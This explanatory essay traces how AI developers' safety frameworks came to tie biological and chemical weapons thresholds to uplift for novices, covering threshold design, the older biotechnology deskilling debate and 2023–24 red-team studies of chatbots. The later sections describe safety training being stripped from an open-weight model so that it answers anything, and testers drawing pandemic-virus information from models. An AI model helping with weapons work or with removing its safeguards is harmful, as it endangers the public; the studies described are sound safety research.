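# How frontier safety frameworks came to set their lowest weapons tier at novice uplift

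## Capability thresholds, uplift and the meaning of novice

A frontier safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer names dangerous capabilities its models might gain and commits to stronger protections for when they do. "Frontier" is the industry's word for the most capable models of the day. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released the first such policy in September 2023. By December 2025 twelve developers had published one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models and proposed such policies in 2023. Eleven of the twelve cover biological weapons in some form, and about half cover all chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Most developers that set a threshold for these weapons start requiring safeguards at roughly the same point, when a model could significantly help someone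 with little specialist training.

Companies wrote these policies voluntarily, and Anthropic still calls its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) voluntary. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to write and publish a framework. OpenAI therefore has two frameworks. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains the company's own rules for the most serious risks, and its later *Frontier Governance Framework* was written to comply with the Californian law and its European counterpart.

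### How a threshold works

Capability thresholds are the central part of a framework. Each threshold is a level of ability that the developer describes and tests new models for. If a model reaches that level, the developer must apply a set of safeguards.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) begins with a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless the company has measures that keep the risk acceptable. One of its thresholds concerned models able to give significant help with CBRN weapons to people whose technical education might stop at an undergraduate degree. Anthropic set two requirements for models above that threshold, both at a standard it called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3).

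One requirement covered what users can get out of the model. In plans from October 2024, which remain on its policy page, Anthropic (2026) described four layers of protection: controls on who gets what kind of access, classifiers that screen questions and answers in real time, slower monitoring afterwards, and a procedure for responding when someone gets around the other three. The other requirement covered theft of the model's weights, the very large file of numbers that makes up a trained model. Anyone who copies that file can run the model on their own machines without the developer's filters, so Anthropic had to guard it against thieves who do not work for a state, for instance by requiring more than one person to approve access.

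OpenAI's framework works the same way, with two thresholds in each risk area, High and Critical. The company may not release a model that reaches High in biology and chemistry until it has safeguards against misuse, and it must have security controls while the model is still in development. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI commits to halting further development until it has specified what safeguards would be adequate. Each step in an ordered list like this is a tier. Google DeepMind calls its main thresholds critical capability levels (CCLs), and in April 2026 it added a lower kind, tracked capability levels (TCLs).

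A developer could base its threshold on training compute instead of capability, but compute is a poor guide to danger, though easy to measure. It could also set a maximum probability of catastrophe, which is much closer to what people care about but very hard to estimate. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, presents capability as the compromise between the two in *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds*.

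Capability is also hard to measure. A weapons threshold is a claim about what people could do with a model, and nobody can test that in full, so developers rely on proxies. OpenAI sets "indicative" scores for automated tests in advance, and its internal Safety Advisory Group weighs the results with other evidence. On 30 October 2026, OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind-6, a biology model, to approved organisations only. The model scored 85.0% on a test of knowledge relevant to biological risk, against an indicative mark of 80%, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026). OpenAI had counted every refusal as a correct answer so that safety training would not hide what the model knew. With that adjustment, the model passed the mark on three of four tests, and OpenAI rated it High. Where the evidence is unclear, OpenAI has sometimes treated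 a model as having crossed the threshold because it could not rule out the capability. The levels themselves may not last, as *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that a new Preparedness Framework was on the way.

### The five parts of a weapons threshold

Two weapons thresholds that look alike can differ in any of five ways: whom the model helps, with what weapon, how much, compared with what, and with what resulting harm. The breakdown below covers these five parts for OpenAI's High threshold and the CBRN threshold in version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, which METR quotes.

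| Part | OpenAI, High (2025) | Google DeepMind, version 3.0 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the model helps | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Actors with low to medium resources |
| With what weapon | Known biological or chemical threats | Any CBRN threat |
| How much | "Meaningful" assistance | Enough, in reference scenarios, to add to expected harm |
| Compared with what | Unlimited use of the tools of 2021 | No generative AI |
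| With what harm | More likely and more frequent terror attacks, within a policy about thousands of casualties | Harm at "severe" scale |

Uplift is how much more a person can achieve with a model than with other available resources, which serve as the baseline. In an invented example, 5 in 100 untrained people could complete some stage of the work with a search engine, and 20 in 100 could with a model. The uplift is 15 percentage points, regardless of how expert the model's answers look. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers some way behind the leaders, includes a similar test in which technically educated non-experts attempt harmless tasks that require the relevant skills, and the developer compares how they do with and without the model.

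Companies mostly describe how large the uplift must be with adjectives such as "significant", "meaningful" or "material". None of the six company thresholds that the Frontier Model Forum collected in May 2025 gives a number. The Forum concedes that this leaves the decision to each developer's judgment and makes results hard to compare across companies. Amazon and Meta add the condition that the person must be able to do the task "reliably" or "consistently", which requires much more than being well informed about it.

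The choice of baseline affects how much uplift a model appears to give. OpenAI compares with the tools of 2021, and Anthropic, in 2025, compared with what was online in 2023. Amazon compares with other publicly available research and tools, so its baseline moves as they improve. If those tools improved until 18 in 100 untrained people in the invented example succeeded without the model, the model would add only 2 points over the moving baseline but still 15 over the old one, and the public would be no safer than before. The Forum gives roughly this reason for fixing a year, but it doubts that a fixed year will hold up in the long run and leaves the question open.

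Even when a threshold is set against a fixed baseline, the moving comparison with other models tends to return at a later stage, and it can lead to milder safeguards for a model that has crossed the threshold. If a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable protections, OpenAI may adjust its own safeguards, provided that this does not meaningfully add to the overall risk, that it announces the change, and that it stays more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) likewise allows the company to consider what other public models can do when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

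The main distinction between weapons is whether the threat is known or novel. A known threat is an agent or weapon that already exists or has been documented, while a novel one would have to be designed. OpenAI's High threshold covers novices who create known threats. Its Critical threshold covers an expert who develops a highly dangerous novel threat, and a model that could carry out the whole process for a known or novel agent without human intervention. Meta grades weapons by impact, medium or high, as well as by novelty. Anthropic's 2025 threshold for people with basic technical backgrounds made no such distinction.

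The amount of harm that frameworks consider varies by orders of magnitude. In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In its Frontier Governance Framework, it uses the much lower figures of the Californian law, more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars in damage from a single incident. Two tiers can even differ only in the level of harm. Google DeepMind's CCLs are for "severe" harm and its new TCLs are for "significant" harm, but according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on Substack, the two CBRN levels refer to the same low- to medium-resourced attacker.

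### Who counts as a novice

Companies disagree on who counts as untrained. The least trained version is a layperson with little or no scientific education. Microsoft's "low-skilled actor" comes close to this, and G42, a developer in the United Arab Emirates, describes someone with only introductory experience of biology. Anthropic's 2025 novice might have an undergraduate degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM). OpenAI uses the word "novice" for anyone with a basic relevant technical background. Microsoft classes someone with a STEM education as a medium-skilled actor, above its lowest level.

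How a company defines "novice" affects when its safeguards begin. A model that helps science graduates past an obstacle may not help a layperson who cannot follow the answer. Other things being equal, if a company defines a novice as someone with a science degree, its models will probably reach the threshold sooner.

Google DeepMind instead defined its threshold by resources, such as money and equipment, rather than skill. Its threshold as of May 2025 referred to a "low-resourced actor", and version 3.0 extended this to medium resources. Read literally, "low-resourced" includes an unemployed virologist but not a millionaire with little knowledge of chemistry. When Anthropic tested for its 2025 threshold, by contrast, it assumed an attacker with funding and up to a year, but no specialised expertise at the start. Many real amateurs would lack both money and skill, so the two definitions overlap,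 but a test designed around one does not show whether a model crosses a threshold based on the other.

Amazon's "non-subject matter expert" is broader still, since it excludes only specialists. A software engineer with a doctorate would qualify. Some developers specify no attacker. xAI, the company behind the Grok models, instead required its model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 of the restricted biology and chemistry questions on an internal test, which measures how well the model's refusals work.

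People who already know the work rank above novices, however a company defines a novice. Microsoft defines an expert as someone with a doctoral-level education in a related field. Meta describes well-resourced groups of highly skilled people, who have money and can divide the work among themselves. State programmes rank highest, and in March 2025 Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially improve the weapons work of a moderately resourced state with its own expert teams. These actors do not need a model to teach them the basics, but it could help them work faster or design something new.

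### Two senses of "lowest tier"

In some frameworks, the lowest tier covers models that pose little danger. Microsoft's "low" tier is for models that refuse weapons questions or give only public information, and the Frontier Model Forum left such levels out when it tabulated its members' thresholds. OpenAI removed "low" and "medium" from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, explaining that they had played no operational role, which left help to novices as the lowest tier. But OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework again lists three CBRN tiers. Tier 1 covers models that offer minimal advantage over a search engine or minor uplift to experts, and Tier 2 is the novice threshold, in almost the same words as before.

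So the novice tier can be first or second on a list and still cover the same thing. Here, "lowest tier" means the lowest one at which the developer must add safeguards, unless otherwise specified, because that sense is more useful.

It is still not obvious why most developers tied their strongest safeguards to help for novices, the least skilled attackers. OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, and Microsoft's, from 2025, both had a "medium" tier for helping experts with known threats, below the tier for helping novices. An expert needs only a little help, so a fairly weak model can supply it, whereas a novice needs a great deal. OpenAI's own assessments followed this order. METR recounts that the company first judged that its o1-preview model could help experts plan around known biological threats, and only later that its deep research system was close to meaningfully helping novices. A developer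 that wanted its strongest safeguards to begin as early as possible could have tied them to help for experts instead.

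## Before chatbots: could new biotechnology make weapons an amateur's work?

Biosecurity specialists were arguing about untrained attackers some twenty years before AI developers wrote thresholds for them. From about 2000 to 2022, they debated whether biotechnology itself was making experts' work possible for amateurs. Those who thought so expected deskilling, a process in which tools, kits and commercial services take over the difficult steps of a technique until it needs little training. Critics replied that laboratory biology depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill people acquire by doing a task or working beside someone who can already do it. Written instructions do not convey that skill, so publishing more of them would not help an amateur much.

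### The case for deskilling

Some of the earliest warnings came from the founders of synthetic biology, a field whose stated aim was to make biology easier to engineer. In a 2003 article, Rob Carlson, one of the field's best-known advocates, predicted that the home molecular laboratory was "not far off" and that skills would inevitably spread. The article also contained the first "Carlson curves", charts of how fast DNA synthesis was becoming cheaper and more productive. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* (Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris, 2014), a critical study of the deskilling literature, collected many such statements and showed how policy experts adopted the idea.

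Experiments made the prospect more concrete. In 2002 a team at Stony Brook in New York produced infectious poliovirus from a published genome sequence and DNA bought by mail order. US government scientists later reconstructed the extinct influenza virus of 1918. In 2006 a *Guardian* journalist had a fragment of smallpox DNA delivered to a home address, and in 2018 a Canadian team published its synthesis of horsepox, a relative of smallpox with a much larger genome than poliovirus. Only the journalist was an amateur, and he had bought just a fragment. Jefferson and colleagues call that the first step in a complicated process.

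Tucker's *Could Terrorists Exploit Synthetic Biology?* (2011) describes how deskilling is supposed to work. A technique starts with a handful of leading research groups. Skilled technicians simplify it, and companies then automate it and sell it as a kit or a service, so the user no longer has to understand how it works. Gerald Epstein, a security analyst, thought whole-genome synthesis was already on this path. Some standard genetic-engineering techniques had already become simple enough for advanced high-school students to carry out. In 2007 Epstein and three co-authors predicted that in ten years it might be easier to synthesise almost any dangerous virus than to obtain it by other means. Tucker points out that they did not suggest people with only basic training would be among the first to do so.

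Politicians were less careful about who could do what. Bill Frist, then US Senate majority leader, warned in 2005 of "a few technicians of middling skill". Hillary Clinton, as Secretary of State, told a 2011 meeting on the Biological Weapons Convention that a crude but effective weapon required college-level chemistry and biology. The same year, two former senators, Bob Graham and Jim Talent, described a small team with graduate training in several disciplines. In the terms that frontier safety frameworks later adopted, Clinton was describing a novice, and Graham and Talent were describing something close to a team of experts. All three warnings supported the conclusion that more people were becoming able to make biological weapons, and the differences in those people's skill attracted little attention.

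Graham and Talent had also chaired a US commission on weapons of mass destruction. In 2008 it judged that terrorists would more likely than not use such a weapon by the end of 2013, and that a biological weapon was more likely than a nuclear one. Other senior figures had forecast a mass-casualty attack within five or ten years, according to *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019). No mass-casualty biological attack came in that time. That counts against the forecasts but does not show why they failed, because there would have been no attack if terrorists lacked either the skill or the interest.

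### What written instructions leave out

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi summed up tacit knowledge in the remark that "we can know more than we can tell". Jefferson and colleagues divide it into three kinds. Some could be written down but hasn't been. Some is bodily, such as a feel for handling a pipette, and comes only with practice. The rest belongs to teams whose members have learned to combine their specialisms, and no single member could take it elsewhere.

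Kathleen Vogel, a scholar of science and security, tested the idea on the poliovirus experiment that had caused so much alarm. She interviewed the researchers and found that one preparation step depended on cues of sight and touch they had taught themselves to recognise. Their published article gave no sign of the difficulty. *The Need for Greater Multidisciplinary, Sociotechnical Analysis* (Vogel, 2013) reports that others who had the materials and the written protocol but lacked this know-how tried to repeat the work and failed. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who has worked with Vogel, says in a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, that a Belgian researcher spent about a year in the New York laboratory learning that step. He mastered it there but could not reproduce it after returning home, perhaps because the water was different.

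Beginners had trouble with much simpler tasks. Jefferson and colleagues draw on studies of iGEM, an international competition in which student teams engineer organisms. One student who had hoped to gain some laboratory experience gave up within weeks, because the project was too short to learn the basics and then apply them. The teams that did well usually had considerable help from senior academics. Members of an amateur group in Manchester found that using the pipette was the hardest part of a routine procedure, and the more experienced among them said it had taken weeks to learn.

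Vogel contrasts two models of how biotechnology spreads. In the "biotech revolution" model, which Epstein presented at a 2012 workshop, materials and information diffuse quickly, and the threat grows as they spread. In the "biotech evolution" model, innovations depend on institutions and local practice, and typically take about 35 years to become useful. That figure comes from commercial products, so it is more a measure of how long industry needs to make a technology profitable than of how soon somebody could misuse it. Still, it suggests that the falling price of DNA is a poor measure of what people can do with it. The price also levelled off in about 2008, and by 2014 it had more or less stopped falling.

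People who expected deskilling had a reasonable answer to the poliovirus study. Vogel had examined an experiment that was new at the time, and new techniques are always hard. The difficulties of 2002 might be gone by 2012 or 2022, since the techniques that had reached high schools must once have needed experts too. Tucker took this argument seriously but thought that deskilling was uneven. Suppliers could deliver DNA to order, but a US government advisory board still described the later laboratory work as "somewhat of an art". Kits did not necessarily remove the need for experience either. In a column, Tucker (2008) had compared future "biohackers" to the writers of computer viruses and said the worry was not far-fetched. By 2011 he thought such scenarios were probably exaggerated, and he called the larger question open.

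Both camps stood to gain from their own accounts. Jefferson and colleagues observe that biologists who promised to make engineering life easy were also unintentionally advertising its dangers, and that security specialists could win attention and money by repeating them. They are equally suspicious of social scientists like themselves, who tend to stress complexity because it shows why people need their expertise. By one estimate, the US government had spent $70 billion or more on civilian biodefence since 2001, which gave all of these groups a stake in the outcome of the argument.

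### Esvelt's numbers

Kevin Esvelt, a biotechnologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made the most quantitative case for the deskilling view. In testimony to the US House of Representatives, Esvelt (2021) said that as far as anyone knew, nobody had access to a credible pandemic-class weapon, but that thousands of people were likely to gain it in the near future. In *Delay, Detect, Defend*, Esvelt (2022) described them as people with doctorates who had the skill to follow the simplest protocols for assembling a virus, and estimated that there were perhaps 30,000. The United States had awarded about 2,500 doctorates in virology in 20 years, and at least three times as many scientists in neighbouring fields had similar skills, for a total of about 10,000. The country trains roughly a third of such scientists worldwide, which gives the estimate of 30,000.

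Esvelt acknowledged the role of tacit knowledge but argued that the writers of modern protocols had set out to make it unnecessary and had largely succeeded. As evidence, he gave typical times for an advance to spread from a leading laboratory: one year until other laboratories reproduce it, three until they adapt it to other uses, five until undergraduates and people with moderate skills can do it, and 12 to 13 until it reaches high-school students.

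These lags are the best evidence in this literature that deskilling happens at a measurable rate. They are weaker evidence about amateurs working alone, because undergraduates learn techniques in equipped laboratories from people who already know them, which is how Vogel and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley say tacit knowledge is passed on. A five-year lag could mean that good protocols have made a teacher unnecessary, or that universities teach the techniques well.

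The people Esvelt counted were also trained scientists rather than novices. In his view, they had the skill to make a pandemic virus but didn't know which virus to make, because nobody had yet publicly identified one likely to cause a new pandemic. Once somebody did, he argued, thousands of people would be able to make it, so he wanted such findings kept out of print. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley drew nearly the opposite lesson from the weapons programmes she studied, where people with plenty of information spent years learning how to use it.

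### Aum Shinrikyo

Both camps cite the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo, which tried to make chemical and biological weapons and succeeded only with the chemical ones. In March 1995 its members released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo underground, killing thirteen people and injuring more than 5,500, according to Zanders's *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*. The sect had worked on biological weapons since 1990 and had tried several times to use them, but made nobody ill. It had money, a well-equipped laboratory and a large scientific library. Seiichi Endo, who led the biological work, had graduate training in virology.

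Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, led a study of the sect, *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and Leighton, 2011), for which the researchers interviewed important members, some of them on death row. At the study's launch, Danzig said that growing bacteria takes a "hands-on feel", whereas with chemical weapons "you follow the recipe" (CNAS, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011). He added that the person following the recipe must be appropriately trained, so he was not claiming that beginners could make chemical weapons.

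Tacit-knowledge scholars see Aum as close to a natural experiment, because the group had nearly everything except the relevant experience and failed. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012), in *Barriers to Bioweapons*, adds organisation to the explanation. Secrecy slows the spread of the knowledge a programme needs, because its members cannot freely consult outsiders or one another. She also argues that experience with one agent hardly transfers to another, so a group that switches agents after failing has to start learning again.

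Esvelt, discussing the same programme, focused on Endo, a trained virologist who had joined a cult that wanted mass death. He thought Endo's example made it likely that others like him exist. He also thought someone with Endo's education and resources could almost certainly now obtain the sort of virus Aum reportedly sought, which would mean that the sect failed because it tried too early.

A single case cannot show whether the group failed because of its members or because of the technology of its time. But the case is more relevant to novices than either camp's use of it suggests. Endo had graduate training, money and five years, and still could not produce a working biological weapon. A layperson in his position would presumably have done worse, and better tools might have enabled Endo to succeed well before they enabled a beginner to.

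### The anthrax letters and the Soviet programme

In the autumn of 2001, someone mailed letters containing anthrax to US media offices and members of Congress. At least 22 people contracted the disease and five died. President George W. Bush treated the attacks as proof that biological weapons in terrorists' hands were a real and extremely dangerous threat. Jefferson and colleagues took them as evidence that bioterrorism tends to be small in scale and aimed more at panic and disruption than at mass death.

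The FBI eventually attributed the letters to a researcher at a US Army biodefence laboratory, who died before prosecutors could charge him. If the FBI was right, the attacker had years of experience with the agent and access to it at work. That fits the claim that skill is the barrier, because the one person who got past it had acquired the skill legitimately, but it fits less well with the claim that such weapons need a team, at least for an attack on this scale. It also suggests that insiders were a more immediate danger than amateurs, which officials seldom mentioned when they talked about garage labs and hackers.

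Much of what scholars know about working life in the Soviet biological weapons programme comes from interviews by Vogel and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley with people who had been part of it. In the 1970s the programme staffed a new facility, Vector, with leading civilian virologists. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley reports that they spent about five years learning to do weapons work, even though experienced scientists from another facility trained them. Veterans of the US programme, which had started without such teachers, told her they needed about two decades to feel they knew their agents well enough. *Analyzing Knowledge Production in Soviet Bioweapons Development*, a case study of a former Soviet plant in Kazakhstan, similarly concluded that money, recipes and equipment were not enough.

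The question had practical consequences when the Soviet Union collapsed. Western governments feared that Soviet scientists would sell their skills abroad, so they paid many of them to stay where they were. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley at first thought this sensible, but later decided it had been a mistake at facilities where teams held the knowledge collectively, because the money kept those teams together and their skills in use.

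Graham and Talent used state programmes differently, as a benchmark. Their 2011 report argued that a small graduate-trained team, using equipment bought online, could now make the weapons that states had built in the 1960s. The comparison assumes that a lack of equipment had held the states back. The interviews suggest otherwise, but they have limits too. Governments wanted reliable military weapons, and a terrorist might settle for much less. People describing their own careers may also overstate how hard the work was, although one Russian weapons scientist at first did the opposite, assuring Ben Ouagrham-Gormley that terrorists could easily make an anthrax weapon. She asked him to go through the stages, and at each one he thought of something else they would have to know. By the end he had changed his mind.

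### The barrier that the AI debate inherited

When developers began writing frontier safety frameworks in 2023, they adopted the view that many people might wish to cause mass harm, but few of them know how, and that this lack of know-how protects everyone else. Both sides of the deskilling debate had helped to form this view. Jefferson and colleagues had doubted the first part, since the terrorists on record had rarely pursued mass casualties with biological agents. But even the critics of the deskilling claim agreed that lack of know-how was a barrier, and they devoted much of their work to showing how high it was.

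They disagreed over what the barrier consisted of, which matters a great deal for how much a language model could help. If people lack information, a system that finds and explains it could remove the barrier, but even excellent answers would leave most of it in place if people lack practical skill or a functioning team. Unwritten know-how falls between these cases. An experienced colleague passes it on by looking at a failed attempt and suggesting what to change, and a chatbot might learn to do some of that.

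Nobody knew how much of the barrier was of this kind. In 2011 Tucker had asked for research into which techniques stop depending on tacit knowledge, and why, so that arguments would no longer rest on anecdote. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley has tried to estimate how long such skills take to fade, but found that the time varies too much with the setting to give a general figure.

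## 2023 to early 2024: studies and testimony on chatbots and biological weapons

Large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, gave researchers a new way to examine the old dispute about information and skill. Researchers could give a model to people without the relevant training and see how far they got. Four teams published such tests between June 2023 and January 2024. All four tested research and planning at a computer but no laboratory work, so the results concern only the information part of the barrier.

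### An hour in a classroom

In 2022, Esvelt estimated that about 30,000 scientists had the skill to assemble a virus. By 2023 he was also worried about people without that skill. *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023), which he co-wrote, describes an exercise from a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Students and instructors without a scientific background formed three groups of three or four and spent an hour asking GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Bing, Bard and several open models how someone might cause a pandemic.

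By the end, the groups had the names of four candidate viruses and references to the laboratory protocols an expert would have chosen. One group also learned that someone without the necessary skill might get an outside laboratory to do the work. The models' safeguards did little to slow the groups, and one group met no refusals. Soice and colleagues concluded that once scientists credibly identified a virus able to cause a pandemic, language models would make it accessible to many people, including some with little laboratory experience.

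The exercise was weak support for such a large claim. It measured what each group reported finding in an hour. No control group attempted the task with only a search engine, and the students could also search the web on their own devices, so it is hard to tell how much of what they found came from the chatbots. The students ran out of time before asking a chatbot to take them through a protocol. The chatbots also left out a requirement that makes one of the four viruses much harder to produce, and a non-scientist would have had little chance of noticing the omission.

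Soice and colleagues call their work a qualitative classroom exercise and say they published it because the results worried them. They acknowledge that chatbots could not yet guide a non-expert to reliably cause a pandemic, but they attribute this more to the lack of a publicly known virus that would do so than to weaknesses in the models. The exercise included no laboratory work, so it could not show whether they were right.

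### Amodei's forecast

On 25 July 2023 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, testified before a US Senate Judiciary subcommittee on the regulation of AI. His opening remarks are available as *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023). He told the senators that Anthropic had spent six months studying the misuse of biology with outside experts. Fox News quoted him as saying that certain steps in making a biological weapon involve knowledge that "can't be found on Google or in textbooks" and require a high level of specialised expertise. TRT World's *US senators alarmed over bioweapons risk by AI* (2023) paraphrased him as worrying that AI could help "otherwise unskilled" people get past such steps.

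Amodei said that a "straightforward extrapolation" from current systems to those expected in two to three years suggested a substantial risk that AI would "fill in all the missing pieces" and enable many more actors to carry out large-scale attacks. The Center for AI Policy's *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing* reproduces the passage and his request that new models be required to pass safety tests before release. He ranked this medium-term danger above both the biases of existing systems and the more distant risks to humanity because it combined "imminence and severity", a phrase quoted in Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Amodei Warns US Senators of AI-Powered Weapons* (2023).

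The senators had to take the underlying study largely on trust, because testimony of this kind gives a conclusion without the scores or comparison group needed to check it. Six months later, OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) listed Anthropic's statements among the findings that models could produce dangerous information. OpenAI knew of only one study, by the research institute RAND, that had compared a model with the internet.

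Amodei's forecast period ran from mid-2025 to mid-2026. In June 2025 Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI expected some successors to its o3 model to reach the High level and was particularly concerned about users with little or no scientific expertise. That timing was close to Amodei's, but OpenAI's expectation was about its own threshold, and a model could reach High without supplying all of the "missing pieces".

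### More attackers or worse weapons

Amodei, like Soice and colleagues, worried mainly that more people would gain access to weapons that experts already knew how to make. In *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023), Jonas Sandbrink, a biosecurity researcher at Oxford, argued that language models mostly widen the group of people who can cause harm, while biological design tools mostly increase the worst harm that anyone can cause. These tools are programs trained on biological data to help design proteins and other agents. Sophisticated groups and states would benefit from them first, since designing a new pathogen would still take great skill and resources. Together, language models and biological design tools could make the worst weapons more destructive and allow more people to make them.

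Sandbrink thought that language models had some advantages over search engines for beginners, because they can combine many sources, adapt explanations to the reader and raise points the reader did not know to ask about. His example was Seiichi Endo of Aum Shinrikyo, who had misunderstood something basic about one of the agents he worked with. When Sandbrink asked ChatGPT about it in June 2023, it readily gave the explanation Endo had needed. But Endo was a trained virologist working outside his speciality, so the case is stronger evidence that chatbots can help scientists with unfamiliar subjects than that they can help laypeople.

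It was less certain whether chatbots could teach practical skill. Sandbrink expected them to pass on tacit knowledge that can be put into words, such as undocumented changes to a protocol, but to help little with the physical feel for the work. He described many of the risks in his article as speculative.

His distinction soon affected what developers tested. OpenAI cited it, along with a similar analysis by other researchers, when it divided the danger into increased access and increased novelty. The company decided to measure access to information about known threats first, because the models of the time were mainly good at combining what people had already written, and it thought help with novel threats was unlikely to come sooner. Testing access naturally leads to comparing people with different amounts of training, so this choice put students and other relative beginners near the centre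 of the research.

Sandbrink did not expect the two categories to remain separate. A language model could learn to operate design tools for someone who did not understand them, and in a later report RAND warns that AI agents may be starting to remove the need for expertise in using such tools. If so, novices would no longer be limited to known threats.

### A model without safeguards

In October 2023 Esvelt's group turned to models that anyone can download. *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* (Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues, 2023) describes a hackathon with 17 people from the Boston area. Some had no background in biology, and others were graduate students in synthetic biology, though not in virology. They had one to three hours to work out how someone might obtain the 1918 influenza virus, and were told to make their pretended malice as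 obvious as possible. The organisers chose this virus because most people now have some immunity to its descendants, so a release would probably not cause a pandemic.

Each participant questioned two versions of Meta's Llama-2-70B, then the largest model with public weights. The "Base" version had Meta's safety training. Other developers had retrained the "Spicy" version to answer everything, for about $200. Meta had spent an estimated $5 million on computing for the original model. Base almost always rejected openly malicious requests, and Spicy nearly always tried to help. All but one participant found Spicy much more useful.

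Gopal and colleagues told participants to be blatant because they wanted to imitate a future model with near-perfect safeguards, and Base came close to that when people announced that they were terrorists. Spicy showed how such a model would behave after someone removed the safeguards. This makes the hackathon a reasonable test of whether safeguards survive the release of a model's weights, and they plainly did not. It is a poor test of uplift because everyone had both models as well as web search, so there was no comparison group with only the internet.

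No participant gathered enough information to obtain the virus, although one came very close. The researchers, who knew what they were looking for, could get all of it from Spicy in under an hour. Part of the difference was that participants lost a lot of time on invented references and false statements that an expert would have ignored. The model contained the information, but people who could not judge its answers had trouble obtaining it. Gopal and colleagues do not separate the results by background, so the participant who came very close may have been a graduate student or a complete beginner. They thought that the models of 2023 were arguably not yet too dangerous to release, but they were confident that later ones would be, and they wanted developers who release weights to be liable for any catastrophe that follows.

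### The missing comparison

These warnings spread widely. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists quotes headlines from the period, including Vox's claim that ChatGPT "could make bioterrorism horrifyingly easy". The article argues that AI as it then existed was unlikely to produce such worst cases.

The main scientific objection to the early studies was that they did not compare what people could learn with a chatbot to what they could have learned without one. Sandbrink raised this objection to the classroom exercise, though he shared the concern behind it. The chatbots had drawn on published papers and public websites, and a determined student might have found the same pages with a search engine. He asked for carefully controlled studies and left open whether the models of the day were any better than a search engine for learning such subjects.

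Gopal and colleagues answered the objection in their paper, writing that "Our claim is not that LLMs provide information that is otherwise unattainable". They argued that people use chatbots for things they could look up because a chatbot saves them the search and simplifies the answer, and that people are more likely to attempt what looks easy. Sandbrink similarly argued that if laboratory work seems more achievable, more groups may try it, which raises the chance that one succeeds.

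This is a fair argument, and a controlled trial would miss much of the effect it describes. Researchers tell participants to attempt the task, so a trial can't show how many people would try because they had a chatbot. It can, however, measure how easy the task is for people once they start. In OpenAI's trial, participants with GPT-4 took about as long as those without it and rated the tasks just as difficult. The only direct measurement for models of that time therefore did not support the idea that a chatbot made the research feel easier.

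### RAND's planning exercise

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, January 2024) was the first published comparison of chatbots with the internet. It describes a red-team study, in which people play the part of attackers. RAND formed 12 teams of three, called cells, and gave them four fictional scenarios. In each scenario, one cell had only the internet, and two others had the internet and one of two unnamed language models from the summer of 2023. RAND assigned these tools at random. The cells had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours of work per member, to write an attack plan.

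Four biologists and four security specialists graded the plans from 1 to 9 for biological and operational feasibility. Mouton and colleagues combined the two grades into a viability score using the geometric mean (the square root of their product), because an attack whose biology does not work will fail however good its logistics are. A plan with grades of 9 and 1 would score 3, whereas an ordinary average would give it 5.

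Each of the 12 main cells was meant to include a strategist, someone with experience in biology and someone who knew language models. RAND added three cells whose members had other backgrounds, and all three worked on the same scenario.

| Members | Tools | Cells | Viability (1 to 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed skills | Internet only | 4 | 3.52 |
| Mixed skills | Internet and model A | 4 | 3.64 |
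| Mixed skills | Internet and model B | 4 | 2.96 |
| Operational experience, little biology | Internet and model A | 1 | 2.12 |
| Operational experience, little biology | Internet and model B | 1 | 1.25 |
| Language model specialists | Internet and model B | 1 | 5.24 |

Taken together, the main cells with a model scored 0.22 points lower than those without. The p-value was 0.64, so if models made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 64% of the time. Mouton and colleagues also examined each model separately and found no significant difference between the cells that used it and those with only the internet. No plan was rated satisfactory.

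With only 12 plans, the study could easily have missed a real effect. A 95% confidence interval calculated from the published scores runs from about 1.2 points worse with a model to about 0.8 points better. Mouton and colleagues acknowledge that a cell's make-up probably mattered much more than its access to a model. The models' safeguards also affected the outcome, so the study did not measure what the models knew. Model A refused so many detailed questions that its users went back to Google. Model B answered more freely, but its answers needed so much checking that one cell thought it had slowed them down.

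RAND publicised the result in stronger terms than the study's design supported. Walsh (2024), in a *Bulletin* article on the limitations of recent studies, quotes RAND's conclusion that language models "do not increase the risk" of a biological attack by a non-state actor. The report itself stated more carefully that attack planning was beyond the models of the time, and that nobody had measured how far beyond. Mouton also warned that later models might close the gap, in remarks quoted by DailyAI.

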